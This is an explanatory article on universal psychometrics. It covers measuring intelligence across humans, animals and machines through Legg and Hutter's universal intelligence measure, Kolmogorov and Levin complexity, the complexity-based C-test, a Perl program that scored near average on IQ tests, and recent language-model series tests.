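# Universal psychometrics: measuring machine abilities across environments, and why scores depend on the environments chosen

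## The measurement problem and the concepts it needs

Universal psychometrics is the study of how to measure the cognitive abilities of any system that can take a test, whether a person, a rat, a chatbot or a swarm of robots. Psychologists developed the methods of ordinary psychometrics, the field behind IQ tests and school assessments, on humans over more than a century. Comparative psychologists have done similar work on animals, often with a different test for each species. Universal psychometrics combines both traditions with ideas from theoretical computer science. Its central question is whether one scale can cover machines, humans and animals.

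The field developed around the work of José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, and David Dowe of Monash University in Australia. Hernandez-Orallo, Dowe and Hernandez-Lloreda (2022), in a report that dates from 2012, defined its scope as the "machine kingdom", which includes all individuals and collectives, whether artificial, biological or hybrid. *Mammals, machines and mind games*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, explains why humans are included. By the Church–Turing thesis, a computer can carry out any procedure that anyone can spell out step by step, so a test that worked for every possible machine would also work for animals and people. That inference assumes that minds are computational, and it leaves open whether such a test exists. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in the *Preface* to the book *The Measure of All Minds*, still listed the possibility of universal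 cognitive tests among the field's questions.

Using a separate test for each kind of subject works for schoolchildren of different ages, but according to Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, it stops working when subjects differ profoundly in speed, senses and surroundings. Some intelligence tests for people include memory and arithmetic tasks, which are trivial for any computer. Rats learn certain relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses, so a visual test may underestimate their intelligence.

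Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, proposed holding the task fixed and changing only the interface, meaning the channel through which the subject receives the task and responds to it. They mention Kate Allatt, a woman with locked-in syndrome. Others thought she was in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. Her abilities stayed the same when the channel changed. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo consider an interface fair if it neither adds nor hides information about the task. A one-to-one translation of the signals meets that condition in principle, but they add that the translation may itself require computation. For example, an encrypted exam paper is a one-to-one translation of the original, but a candidate would have to decrypt it before answering.

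### The loop of action, observation and reward

Experimenters cannot explain to a rat what a test requires, so they reward the behaviour they want and let the animal work out the rest. The same method suits a machine that may not understand language. However, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, a low score may mean either that the subject could not solve the task or that it never found out what the task was.

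They illustrate this with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one, and then the next round begins. In the field's terms, the player is the *agent*, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the *environment*. The guess is an *action*, the coins as they land are an *observation*, and the dollar or nothing that the player receives is a *reward*.

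When two fair coins are tossed, exactly one head turns up half the time, so an agent that always guesses "one" earns 50 cents a round on average, and no other strategy beats it. If each coin instead lands heads four times in five, two heads turn up 64% of the time and one head only 32%, so always guessing "one" earns half as much as always guessing "two". An agent that counts the heads and changes its guess accordingly will do well with either pair of coins. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence to reward this kind of adaptability.

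The game produces a history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…, where o, r and a stand for observations, rewards and actions. An agent, written π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given the history so far. An environment, written μ, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward. These definitions don't depend on how the agent works internally, so a learning algorithm and a person pressing buttons both count as agents.

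An agent's *value* in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there:

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …]

E is the average over all possible courses of the interaction, since both sides may act partly at random. In an endless game the sum can grow without limit, and the usual remedy is to discount later rewards. If each round of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten rounds away counts as about 0.42, and the same reward a hundred rounds away as about 0.004.

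The choice of discount factor can determine which agent scores higher. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and leads by 936 to 900 at round 1,000. A discount factor of 0.95 makes an agent look about 20 rounds ahead, far too few for the later rewards to make up for the exploration. Legg and Hutter did not want a free parameter to decide which agent scores higher, so they dropped discounting and allowed only environments whose rewards never total more than 1. Value then lies between 0 and 1, and the preference for early or late reward becomes part of the environment.

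In the coin game, the guesses affect the winnings but not the tosses. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, call such environments passive. A test made of them is a *non-interactive test*, in which the subject's earlier answers don't influence later questions. Most IQ tests are of this kind. In an *interactive test*, the subject's actions change what it sees next, as a wrong turn in a maze does. Feedback alone does not make a test interactive, since the coin player gets feedback after every guess but cannot affect the next toss. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, preferred interactive tests because success in the world takes "more than an insightful spectator". Hernández-Orallo and Dowe agree that interactive tests require planning as well as prediction. In practice, though, two subjects who act differently in such a test soon face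 different situations, so an examiner can no longer compare their answers question by question.

### One score from many environments

Skill at one game is not what anyone means by intelligence. Legg and Hutter condensed a collection of psychologists' definitions into the phrase "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Turning that into a number means combining many values into one. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, gives the general form as a weighted average:

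Φ(π) = p(μ₁)·V(π, μ₁) + p(μ₂)·V(π, μ₂) + …

The weights p add up to 1 and make up the *environment distribution*. Each weight sets how much its environment counts, or how often a tester sampling environments at random will pick it.

Suppose two agents are tested in two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.3 in the card game, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.6. If the maze has weight w and the card game has weight 1 − w, A's average is 0.3 + 0.6w and B's is 0.6 − 0.1w. A has the higher average only when the maze has more than 3/7 of the weight.

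| Weight on the maze | A's average | B's average | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.575 | B |
| 3/7 (about 0.43) | 0.557 | 0.557 | tie |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.525 | A |

Even exact measurements of all four values would not settle which agent is more able, because the answer depends on w, which is not a property of either agent. The ranking holds for every choice of weights only if one agent does at least as well as the other in every environment.

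Giving up averages doesn't remove the choice either. Hernández-Orallo lists two other common ways to combine results, which are to take the agent's worst result or its best. B wins on worst results (0.5 against 0.3) and A on best results (0.9 against 0.6). Scoring scales also weight tasks, though less visibly. If one task is worth up to 1 point and another up to 10,000, the second will far outweigh the first unless someone rescales them.

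Designers of human tests also face this problem. Under the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003), developers who give items different weights should document how they chose the weights. If the weights come from data, the sample should be large and represent the people the test is intended for. For a test meant for every possible system, it is hard to say what a representative sample would be.

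A test cannot give infinitely many environments equal weight, because the weights must sum to one, and the same number added endlessly gives either zero or infinity. Equal treatment also conflicts with the "no free lunch" theorems. If a test includes all possible problems, and shuffling them would leave their probabilities unchanged, then every method does equally well on average, because each problem on which a method succeeds has a counterpart on which it fails. Such a test can't distinguish a capable method from random guessing. Hernández-Orallo considers those conditions unrealistic, since problems in the world do not come from series of random bits and a problem and its opposite are rarely equally likely. If that is right, a useful distribution has to favour some environments over others, and we need a principle for choosing which.

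### Simplicity as a source of weights

Legg and Hutter chose the principle of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests already rely on it. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. The examiner marks 58 as wrong only because its rule is more complicated. A test built on this preference must use a definition of "complicated" that does not depend on human taste.

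Algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science, supplies one. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

K_U(x) = the smallest l(p) among all programs p for which U(p) = x

Here l(p) is the length of program p, and U is the *reference machine*, the computer or programming language in which we measure program lengths. U must be universal, meaning that it can run any computation, as most programming languages can. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. At any given length, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

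The same object can have a longer shortest program in one language than in another. The *invariance theorem* limits the difference. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c(U, V) such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c(U, V)

The constant depends on the two machines and not on x, because each machine can run an interpreter for the other. A program written for U runs on V when preceded by a U-interpreter, so moving to V adds at most the length of that interpreter. Proofs about what the constant means for test scores began to appear in 2009.

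K has one serious practical defect: no algorithm can compute it for every object. To be sure that no shorter program prints x, one would have to know which of the shorter programs will ever stop running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide that. A common substitute is *Levin complexity*, written Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt_U(x) = the smallest value of l(p) + log time(U, p, x) among all programs p for which U(p) = x

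Time here means steps of computation rather than seconds, so a faster chip leaves Kt unchanged. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time adds as much to the total as one extra bit of program. Suppose a 20-bit program needs 2³⁰ steps to print x, while a 35-bit program needs only 2¹⁰. Their totals are 20 + 30 = 50 and 35 + 10 = 45, so Levin's measure favours the longer, faster program. Kt is computable because the search for it can end. Once some program has produced x with a total of 45, every program that is longer than 45 bits or runs for more than 2⁴⁵ steps can be ruled out, which leaves only finitely many candidates. Legg and Hutter point out that Kt keeps the invariance property only if the machines can simulate each other in linear time, that is, with a slowdown of no more than a fixed factor.

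The *universal distribution* turns complexity into weights by giving an object x the weight 2^−K(x). Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight, so an object of complexity 10 gets 1/1,024 and one of complexity 20 gets about a millionth. For the weights to have a finite total, the reference machine must be prefix-free, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. The total then cannot exceed 1.

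An environment that a computer can simulate also has a shortest program, so it has a complexity K(μ) and a weight 2^−K(μ). Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of an agent's values across these environments, each multiplied by the environment's weight. Suppose the maze and the card game were the only environments, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1. If the maze is one bit simpler than the card game, it gets 2/3 of the weight and agent A leads. If it is one bit more complex, it gets 1/3, which is below the 3/7 at which the agents tie, and B leads.

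Complexity differs from *difficulty*, which is how hard a task is to solve. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with a very intricate structure that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Describing this environment takes a long program, but an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score.

### What human testing contributes

In human psychometrics, a test consists of *items*, the single questions or exercises that an examiner scores separately. The items matter mainly as evidence of a *latent ability*, which examiners cannot observe directly and must infer from the pattern of answers. Hernández-Orallo describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs, properties that a theory has to define before anyone can measure them. The best-known construct is the g factor, or general intelligence, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced to explain why people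 who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others.

A good test must be reliable and valid. *Reliability*, in Lumen Learning's textbook definition, is the consistency of measurement, so the same person, tested again soon afterwards, should get about the same score. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The term goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written after a committee of the American Psychological Association had struggled to decide what a publisher should check before selling a test. A test can be highly reliable without being valid. A pocket calculator, for example, gets the same perfect score on an arithmetic test every time. A person's high score on that test might be some evidence of wider mental ability, but the calculator's score is evidence only of arithmetic.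 Validity therefore depends on the kind of subject as well as the test, and a test validated on people has to be validated again on machines.

Correlations between test scores provide part of the evidence for validity. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this to benchmarks for mathematical reasoning in language models. If the benchmarks measure the same thing, the models' scores on them should correlate. Developers of AI tests have been slow to adopt such standards. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, calls for better practice in establishing validity, and offers a checklist.

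Human tests also depend heavily on *scoring against a population*. The intelligence quotient (IQ) was originally the ratio of the age a child performed at to the child's actual age, multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. The modern IQ measures how far a person is from the average of a reference group. The average is set at 100, and one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. If the group averages 40 correct answers with a standard deviation of 8, someone with 52 correct answers is one and a half standard deviations above average and has an IQ of 122.5. The score has no meaning apart from the group. The group also determines an item's difficulty, since a hard item is one that few members solve.

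It is not obvious what the reference group for machines should be. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, call the idea of an average machine "ridiculous". People belong to one species, so a test can take many similarities between them for granted, but a machine may show any behaviour that someone can program. A programmer could write one that fails every easy item and solves every hard one. Populations of programs are also easy to manipulate. Adding a million copies of a weak program to the reference group would raise the quotient of every better program without improving any of them. The g factor has the same problem because it is derived from correlations across a population. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo doubt that anyone can yet say whether machines have one.

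Their objection does not rule out every use of a reference group. Researchers do estimate abilities from the results of whatever AI models are available, but Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, consider such a population a very volatile reference point, because the models improve so quickly that a score of 100 would mean something different every year. They prefer to define levels of ability by what a task demands, and then to tie each level to the share of the world's human population that could succeed at it. This makes the scale for machines steadier, but it again depends on a comparison with humans.

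Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argued that the difficulty of an item should be derived from the item itself, without reference to a population. With a mathematical measure, such as one based on Kolmogorov complexity, a tester would know how hard a question is before any human, animal or machine has tried to answer it.

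## 1997–2003: Series tests built from complexity, and a program that passed IQ tests

Two pairs of researchers tried to base intelligence tests on algorithmic information theory. David Dowe and Alan Hájek published their proposal in Australia in 1997. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado, working independently in Spain, followed in 1998. Both pairs held that understanding something means having a short description of it.

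### Compression problems in the Turing test

In Alan Turing's imitation game, now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle objected that a machine could pass without real intelligence. In Legg and Hutter's summary, it might look up each reply in a very large table.

Dowe and Hájek answered by requiring that the machine also have "a concise, compressed representation of the subject domain", as quoted in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003). A look-up table does not meet this requirement. For example, a table of the sums of all pairs of three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, while the rules for adding in columns fit on a page and also work for longer numbers.

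To test for this, Dowe and Hájek proposed adding problems of inductive inference, in which the subject has to find the rule behind some data. They took their standard for a good rule from minimum message length, which treats the data as a message in two parts, first a theory and then whatever the theory leaves unexplained. The best theory makes the whole message shortest. For example, the even numbers up to 2,000 with three misprints would fill pages if listed in full, but the rule plus three corrections fits in a line or two. A theory elaborate enough to predict the misprints too would probably lengthen the first part by more than it shortened the second.

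Dowe and Hájek regarded inductive inference as necessary for intelligence, though possibly not sufficient. Their proposal does not fully escape the original objection, which Legg and Hutter point out applies to any test that considers only outward behaviour. To be sure that a machine has a compressed representation, an examiner must look inside it. The Turing test also gives a verdict rather than a score, and extra problems produce a scale only if someone can say how hard each one is.

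### How the C-test makes and grades a letter series

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado used only the induction problems, without the conversation. In their C-test (the C stands for comprehension), the subject sees the beginning of a series of letters and has to continue it, as in many IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, describes it as the first test based on algorithmic information theory to be implemented.

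The designers first chose a reference machine, a minimal computer with a few instructions that can run any computation. They then enumerated programs for this machine and recorded the letters each one printed. They measured the difficulty of a series by its Levin complexity, Kt, which is the smallest sum of program length and the logarithm of running time among the programs that print the series. In practice, Kt is roughly the number of instructions in the shortest such program.

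The remaining step was to remove ambiguous series. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives the example a, b, b, c, c. If the rule is to print the nth letter n times, the next letter is c. If the rule is to print a once and each later letter twice, the next letter is d. The programs for these rules have similar lengths, so neither answer is clearly right and the C-test rejects the series. It accepts a, b, c, a because every short program that prints those four letters continues with b. A competing rule counts only if it accounts for every letter shown without listing exceptions. Otherwise, any series could be made ambiguous by taking its rule and adding an exception for the next letter.

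One of the published items has complexity 12:

a, a, z, c, y, e, x, …

The letters in odd positions are a, z, y, x, moving back through the alphabet one step at a time and wrapping from a to z. Those in even positions are a, c, e, moving forward two steps at a time. The eighth letter is in an even position, so the answer is g. A program for this series keeps two letters in memory, both starting at a. It prints one and moves it back one step, prints the other and moves it forward two, then repeats. The published item of complexity 9, which is a, d, g, j with the answer m, needs only one letter in memory.

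A program that stores the seven visible letters and prints them repeatedly would predict "a" instead of "g". This program grows with every letter shown, while the two-letter program stays the same size. After three letters, the two programs might be close in size, so a complicated pattern needs a longer opening than a simple one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add that the ban on close rivals also reduces, but does not remove, the test's dependence on the choice of reference machine.

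Levin complexity suits this purpose because of its link to search. A solver that knows nothing about letter series can try programs systematically, giving the short ones more running time. Levin showed that such a search finds a program p of length l(p) after at most about 2^l(p) × time(p) steps. The base-2 logarithm of that number is l(p) + log time(p), the quantity Kt minimises. An item's difficulty is therefore the logarithm of the work needed to solve it from scratch.

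The examiner has to do the same work to grade the item. On a computer that runs a billion steps a second, a search of 2⁴⁰ steps takes about 18 minutes, one of 2⁵⁰ steps about 13 days, and one of 2⁶⁰ steps more than 36 years. The C-test measures program length in instructions rather than bits, so the work grows faster with each point of difficulty. A machine with eight instructions, for example, has about 2 million programs of length 7 and 4.4 trillion of length 14. The examiner must also search somewhat past the simplest program to rule out other candidates. Hernández-Orallo now calls this kind of enumeration intractable.

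### Scoring the test and trying it on people

Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, gives the score of a subject π as a sum over levels of difficulty h:

I(π) = Σ hᵉ × (share of the series of difficulty h that π continues correctly)

Every level counts equally when the exponent e is 0, but when e is 1, a series of difficulty 14 counts twice as much as one of difficulty 7. Suppose a test covers levels 7 to 14. One subject solves everything up to level 10 and nothing above it, and another solves half the series at every level. Both score 4 with e = 0, but with e = 1 the first scores 34 and the second 42. The C-test defines difficulty without reference to any population, but someone still has to decide how much each level counts.

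Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado tested people on series with difficulties from 7 to 14. Series below 7 looked trivial to them, and those above 14 were a real challenge. The same people also took IQ tests, and those who did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the other. People also failed more often as the series became more complex. This matters more for universal psychometrics than the link with IQ scores, because the designers had calculated the difficulties without any data about people.

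The evidence is preliminary. In 2012, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo described the trial's correlation with IQ as strong but gave neither a coefficient nor the number of subjects. They acknowledged the limits of an "amateur experimentation procedure" and noted that many other difficult tasks also correlate with IQ. Hernández-Orallo later described the success rate as very small from difficulty 8 onwards, which he considered a practical advantage because testers can concentrate on a short range. If he is right about the success rate, most of the levels in the trial were too hard to tell people apart.

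### A program of 960 lines

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado had planned to give the C-test to machines as well, but a student project at Monash University made that plan look less promising. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe reported that a Perl program of about 960 lines had scored close to the human average on a collection of IQ tests. Dowe later described the work as a quarter of a semester's effort by a third-year undergraduate.

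The program searches each question for keywords. If it finds "next" and "sequence" followed by digits, it treats the question as a number series and tries a short list of rules. These include arithmetic progressions (7, 10, 13, 16), geometric progressions (3, 6, 12, 24) and mixtures of the two such as 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, where each number is twice the previous one minus 1. They also include Fibonacci series, where each number is the sum of the two before it, and variants such as 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, where each number is that sum plus 2. For questions that ask for a group of letters to complete two words, the program tries every candidate in a list of 25,143 words.

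The program had no method for pictures, number grids, codes, directions, comparisons or finding the odd one out. When it could not process a question with n possible answers, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/n of a point, the average score from guessing. They also retyped most questions into a form the program could read. For instance, "wi..nt" became "2-wi-nt".

| Test | Program's score | Stated human average |
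|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 | 100 |
| Eysenck, tests 1 to 8 | 107.5, 107.5, 101, 103.25, 107.5, 95, 112.5, 110 | 90–110 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| I.Q. test from Norway | 60 | 100 |
| Average of all twelve | 96.27 | 92–108 |

The program's scores varied widely around the overall average, from 59 to 112.5. Eight of the twelve tests came from the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and the program averaged 105.5 on those. It averaged about 68 on the last three tests in the table. Sanghi and Dowe found that it did well on tests that relied on mathematics and pattern recognition and badly on those that relied on language and general knowledge. They had written beforehand that a program's performance should ideally not depend on the particular test, since a person who scored over 120 on one and under 50 on another would be very unusual. The gap between the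 program's highest and lowest scores was fairly close to that.

Sanghi and Dowe's own explanation was that an IQ test takes little intelligence to administer, because it is little more than a list of questions with known answers. But a judge in a Turing test can follow up on a strange reply, and a programmer can't prepare for that by studying old tests.

The program was a problem for the C-test as well. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, it solved some series of high complexity and could score slightly better than people overall. The complexity values can still be correct, because they measure the work of a solver that starts from nothing, and a programmer who writes in a rule for arithmetic progressions has already done part of the search. Similarly, *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) notes that a program that knows only arithmetic and geometric series will still earn marks if such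 series are common enough in the test. A high C-test score can therefore result from induction by the solver or by its programmer.

Later software did better on number series by searching for patterns instead of consulting a list. The system in *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* looks for short descriptions using limited computing resources, modelled on human cognition. It solved 28 of the 38 number series in an IQ test called the IST, more than the human average. The mathematics packages Maple and Mathematica solved 9 each, and WolframAlpha solved 12.

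### The dispute over IQ tests for machines

After IBM's computer Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, proposed a better trial. The journal's editorial board and members of the International Society for Intelligence Research would assemble a unique set of intelligence tests, which Watson or any other computer could take to receive an actual IQ. The challenge had two levels, and programmers would know the types of test in advance only at the lower one. Detterman would call a machine truly intelligent only if it passed at the higher level.

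Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski had already taken a similar view in 2003, in an approach they called "psychometric AI". They proposed counting a machine as intelligent if and only if it did very well on every recognised and validated intelligence test for people.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed with Detterman that IQ tests are a better guide than chess or quiz shows, but doubted that the tests would keep their meaning when a machine took them. The Perl program had already passed some tests it had not seen before, and nobody thought it intelligent. The board could find questions that ordinary people pass and the program fails, but programmers would then improve the program and the board would need new questions. Websites go through the same cycle with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors type to show they are human. Questions chosen because current machines fail them do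 separate people from those machines, but there is no particular reason to expect them to measure intelligence well.

Detterman's side could reply that some tests are known to be better measures than others, and that a board could choose those with a high *g loading*, meaning a high correlation with the general factor g. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo answered that loadings found in people do not carry over to machines. Completing a series has a high loading in people, yet a short program can do it. Reading distorted letters presumably has a very low loading, since people do it without thinking, but many machines still failed at it in 2012.

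Legg and Hutter had written in 2007 that IQ tests rely on the assumption that the subject is not just a collection of special-purpose algorithms for common test questions. That assumption is safe for a person, or even an ape, but a computer may be exactly such a collection, and could get a respectable IQ score while being almost useless at anything else. Detterman's higher level partly meets this objection, because a programmer can't write special rules for unknown kinds of question. It doesn't settle how many kinds of question a test needs before success on the test is evidence of ability on other problems.

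### Language models on reasoning and series tests

Large language models have changed this dispute, because nobody wrote them to pass one kind of test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that on the LSAT, the reasoning exam for admission to American law schools, OpenAI's GPT-5 missed one of 77 questions, which still earns the maximum score of 180. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, missed none. Five of the six leading models tested scored above 97% on more than 1,000 questions. Rewording the instructions or shuffling the answer choices made no difference. Turning off the phase in which the models reason before answering lowered their scores by 3 to 8 percentage points.

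These checks show that the scores are stable and do not come from a crude trick such as favouring one answer position, but they do not establish that a score of 180 means the same thing for a model as for a law student. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) raises two doubts about IQ tests in particular. Researchers have already built systems specifically to solve IQ problems, and if they pursued IQ scores they might train models on one subtest after another instead of improving the models' ability to generalise. The training data may also overlap with the tests, in which case models trained on more data would score higher without being more intelligent.

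Questionnaires designed for people give further reason for caution, although they measure traits and attitudes rather than ability. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reviews studies in which the factors behind models' answers to personality tests were arbitrary and did not match those in people. In another study it covers, an anxiety test was acceptably reliable for only 6 of 12 models.

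Hernández-Orallo returned to series in 2026 with C-test ONE, which generates fresh items and takes prior knowledge into account. The reference machine is now a language model, and a program is a phrase in English such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A phrase's cost depends on how probable the model finds it after seeing the opening terms t:

c(p | t) = −log₂ P(p | t)

A phrase with a probability of 1/1,024 thus costs 10 bits. The difficulty of the continuation s is

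Kt(s | t) = the smallest value of c(p | t) + log₂ τ among all phrases p that lead the model from t to s

where τ is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that the model processes on the way. If the model sees 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and continues correctly without a hint, the phrase can be empty and only the time term remains.

A second language model generates the patterns and searches for rivals, replacing the old enumeration. One pattern takes the first letter of each chemical element's symbol, giving H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N. The seventh letter rules out a rival pattern that keeps repeating the first six. Of 151 items, 107 gave consistent results, and 71 of those had no close rival. The reference machine, a small open model, Qwen3-14B, could solve 51 of the 71 with a suitable hint, and those 51 made up the final test. Twelve language models were then asked to give the next five terms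 of each series.

Harder items had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between Kt and success. Leaving out the time term gives −0.78, so running time adds almost nothing to the correlation. Even the number of bits needed to encode the opening terms, without any search for a pattern, gives −0.68. Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. On the fitted curves, this is about 160 bits for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve, and about 9 for the small model OLMo-2-7B. The larger figure places GPT-5.6 Sol on a scale that depends on the probabilities Qwen3-14B assigns. It can't be the amount of work GPT-5.6 Sol did, because no computer could carry out a blind search of 2¹⁶⁰ steps.

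The hardest item was at 380 bits, and above 190 bits GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate was below one third. A weaker model can therefore help set and grade questions that a stronger one usually fails, although few items are in that range. Hernández-Orallo contrasts this with the ARC puzzles, whose makers have had to redesign them as models caught up.

*SuperARC*, a rival test by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, takes the opposite view of prior knowledge. It is meant to measure ability without depending on human questions or expected answers, and it uses mostly binary sequences. Hernández-Orallo objects that it treats shared culture as contamination, and that without a rule against rival patterns, a sequence may have more than one defensible continuation. *SuperARC* does avoid an acknowledged bias of C-test ONE, whose items are in English and draw mostly on Western culture.

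### What a series test leaves out

In a C-test, the subject has all the information it needs from the start, so it does not have to explore or give up a reward now for information that will help later. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe list planning, perception, selective attention and memory among the abilities that an active environment calls on but a good C-test score does not fully require. Hernández-Orallo had suggested early on presenting the exercises one by one, showing the correct answer after each guess and perhaps adding rewards and penalties. That would help subjects that cannot read instructions, but the test would still be non-interactive.

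The C-test's way of grading items also depends on the subject observing the series without affecting it. The program that generates a series is the pattern that the subject has to find, so the task and its solution have the same complexity. In an interactive task, the two complexities can differ. For example, always turning left may be enough to get out of a maze with thousands of rooms.

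## 2005–2007: Intelligence defined as performance over all computable environments

To cover tasks like the maze, a measure has to score what a subject does as well as what it predicts. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, then at the IDSIA research institute in Switzerland, developed such a measure between 2005 and 2007. It grew out of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), which describes an ideal agent called AIXI and a way of ranking other agents. Their published argument instead begins with what people mean by the word "intelligence".

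### From seventy definitions to one sentence

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions, of which 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter. Three features recur in these definitions: intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with an environment, it is related to success at some goal, and it depends on adapting to different goals and environments. The psychologist Walter Bingham, for instance, wrote of the ability "to solve new problems". Robert Sternberg stressed that people's goals differ, from getting good grades to becoming a basketball player or an actress. Legg and Hutter combined the three features into their own definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they had used in almost the same form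 in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005).

Some definitions do not fit so easily. Lewis Terman called intelligence the ability to carry on abstract thinking, but Legg and Hutter think this only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking. V. A. C. Henmon's 1921 definition included "knowledge possessed", and they ask whether a library would then be intelligent. A statement signed by 52 experts lists reasoning, planning and quick learning. Legg and Hutter treat such capacities as causes of intelligence, which they define as success across environments. In their view, other capacities that humans lack might also produce that success.

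A psychologist could agree that reasoning helps people achieve goals but deny that intelligence consists of achieving them. The collection shows that the goal-based view is common among experts, but this can't settle the disagreement.

### The formula and its parts

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, and its "ability to achieve" is V(π, μ), the total reward it can expect in environment μ. The goal has no symbol of its own because each environment's rewards define one. The "wide range" is the set E, and the factor 2^−K(μ) gives simpler environments more weight. Legg and Hutter number the environments in an infinite list, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number of μ. The weights add up to less than 1, so Υ is a weighted sum and not quite an average.

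E contains every environment that a computer can simulate and that meets a condition on rewards. Without the restriction to computable environments, most members of E would have no finite description, so nobody could run them on a computer, and they would contain little structure for an agent to learn. Computable environments can still involve chance, because a program only has to give the probability of each outcome. No program can predict the tosses of a fair coin, but a program can assign each side a probability of one half.

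Some critics objected that the real universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter answered that no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense, including those of quantum theory. They added that even if someone found an exception, a computable approximation would still be very accurate in a huge range of situations.

The condition on rewards is the cap of 1 described earlier. Legg and Hutter chose it over a discount factor because however far ahead a discount factor makes an agent look, some task requires looking further. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also considered dividing the reward in round i by i², which would make an agent look further ahead as it got older, much as people of age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead. They preferred the cap because it is simpler.

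The cap on total reward excludes from E a game that gives one point every round forever, unless someone rescales its rewards so that they shrink. The rescaling determines how much the early rounds matter. Reward schedules with short programs, such as halving the reward every round, also get more weight than those that need longer programs.

### A robot with three buttons

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give an example that satisfies the cap. In each round a ball appears at random in one of three cells, and a robot presses one of three buttons. If the button matches the cell, the robot earns a reward, which is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. If it doesn't match, the robot earns nothing. A robot that always presses the first button is right one time in three, so its value is

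V = 1/3 · (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1/3 · 1 = 1/3

The same sum gives the values of other agents.

| Agent | Value |
|---|---|
| Always presses the first button | 0.333 |
| Presses buttons at random | 0.333 |
| Presses the first button for ten rounds, then the matching one | 0.334 |
| Presses the first button for three rounds, then the matching one | 0.417 |
| Always presses the matching button | 1 |
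| Never presses the matching button | 0 |

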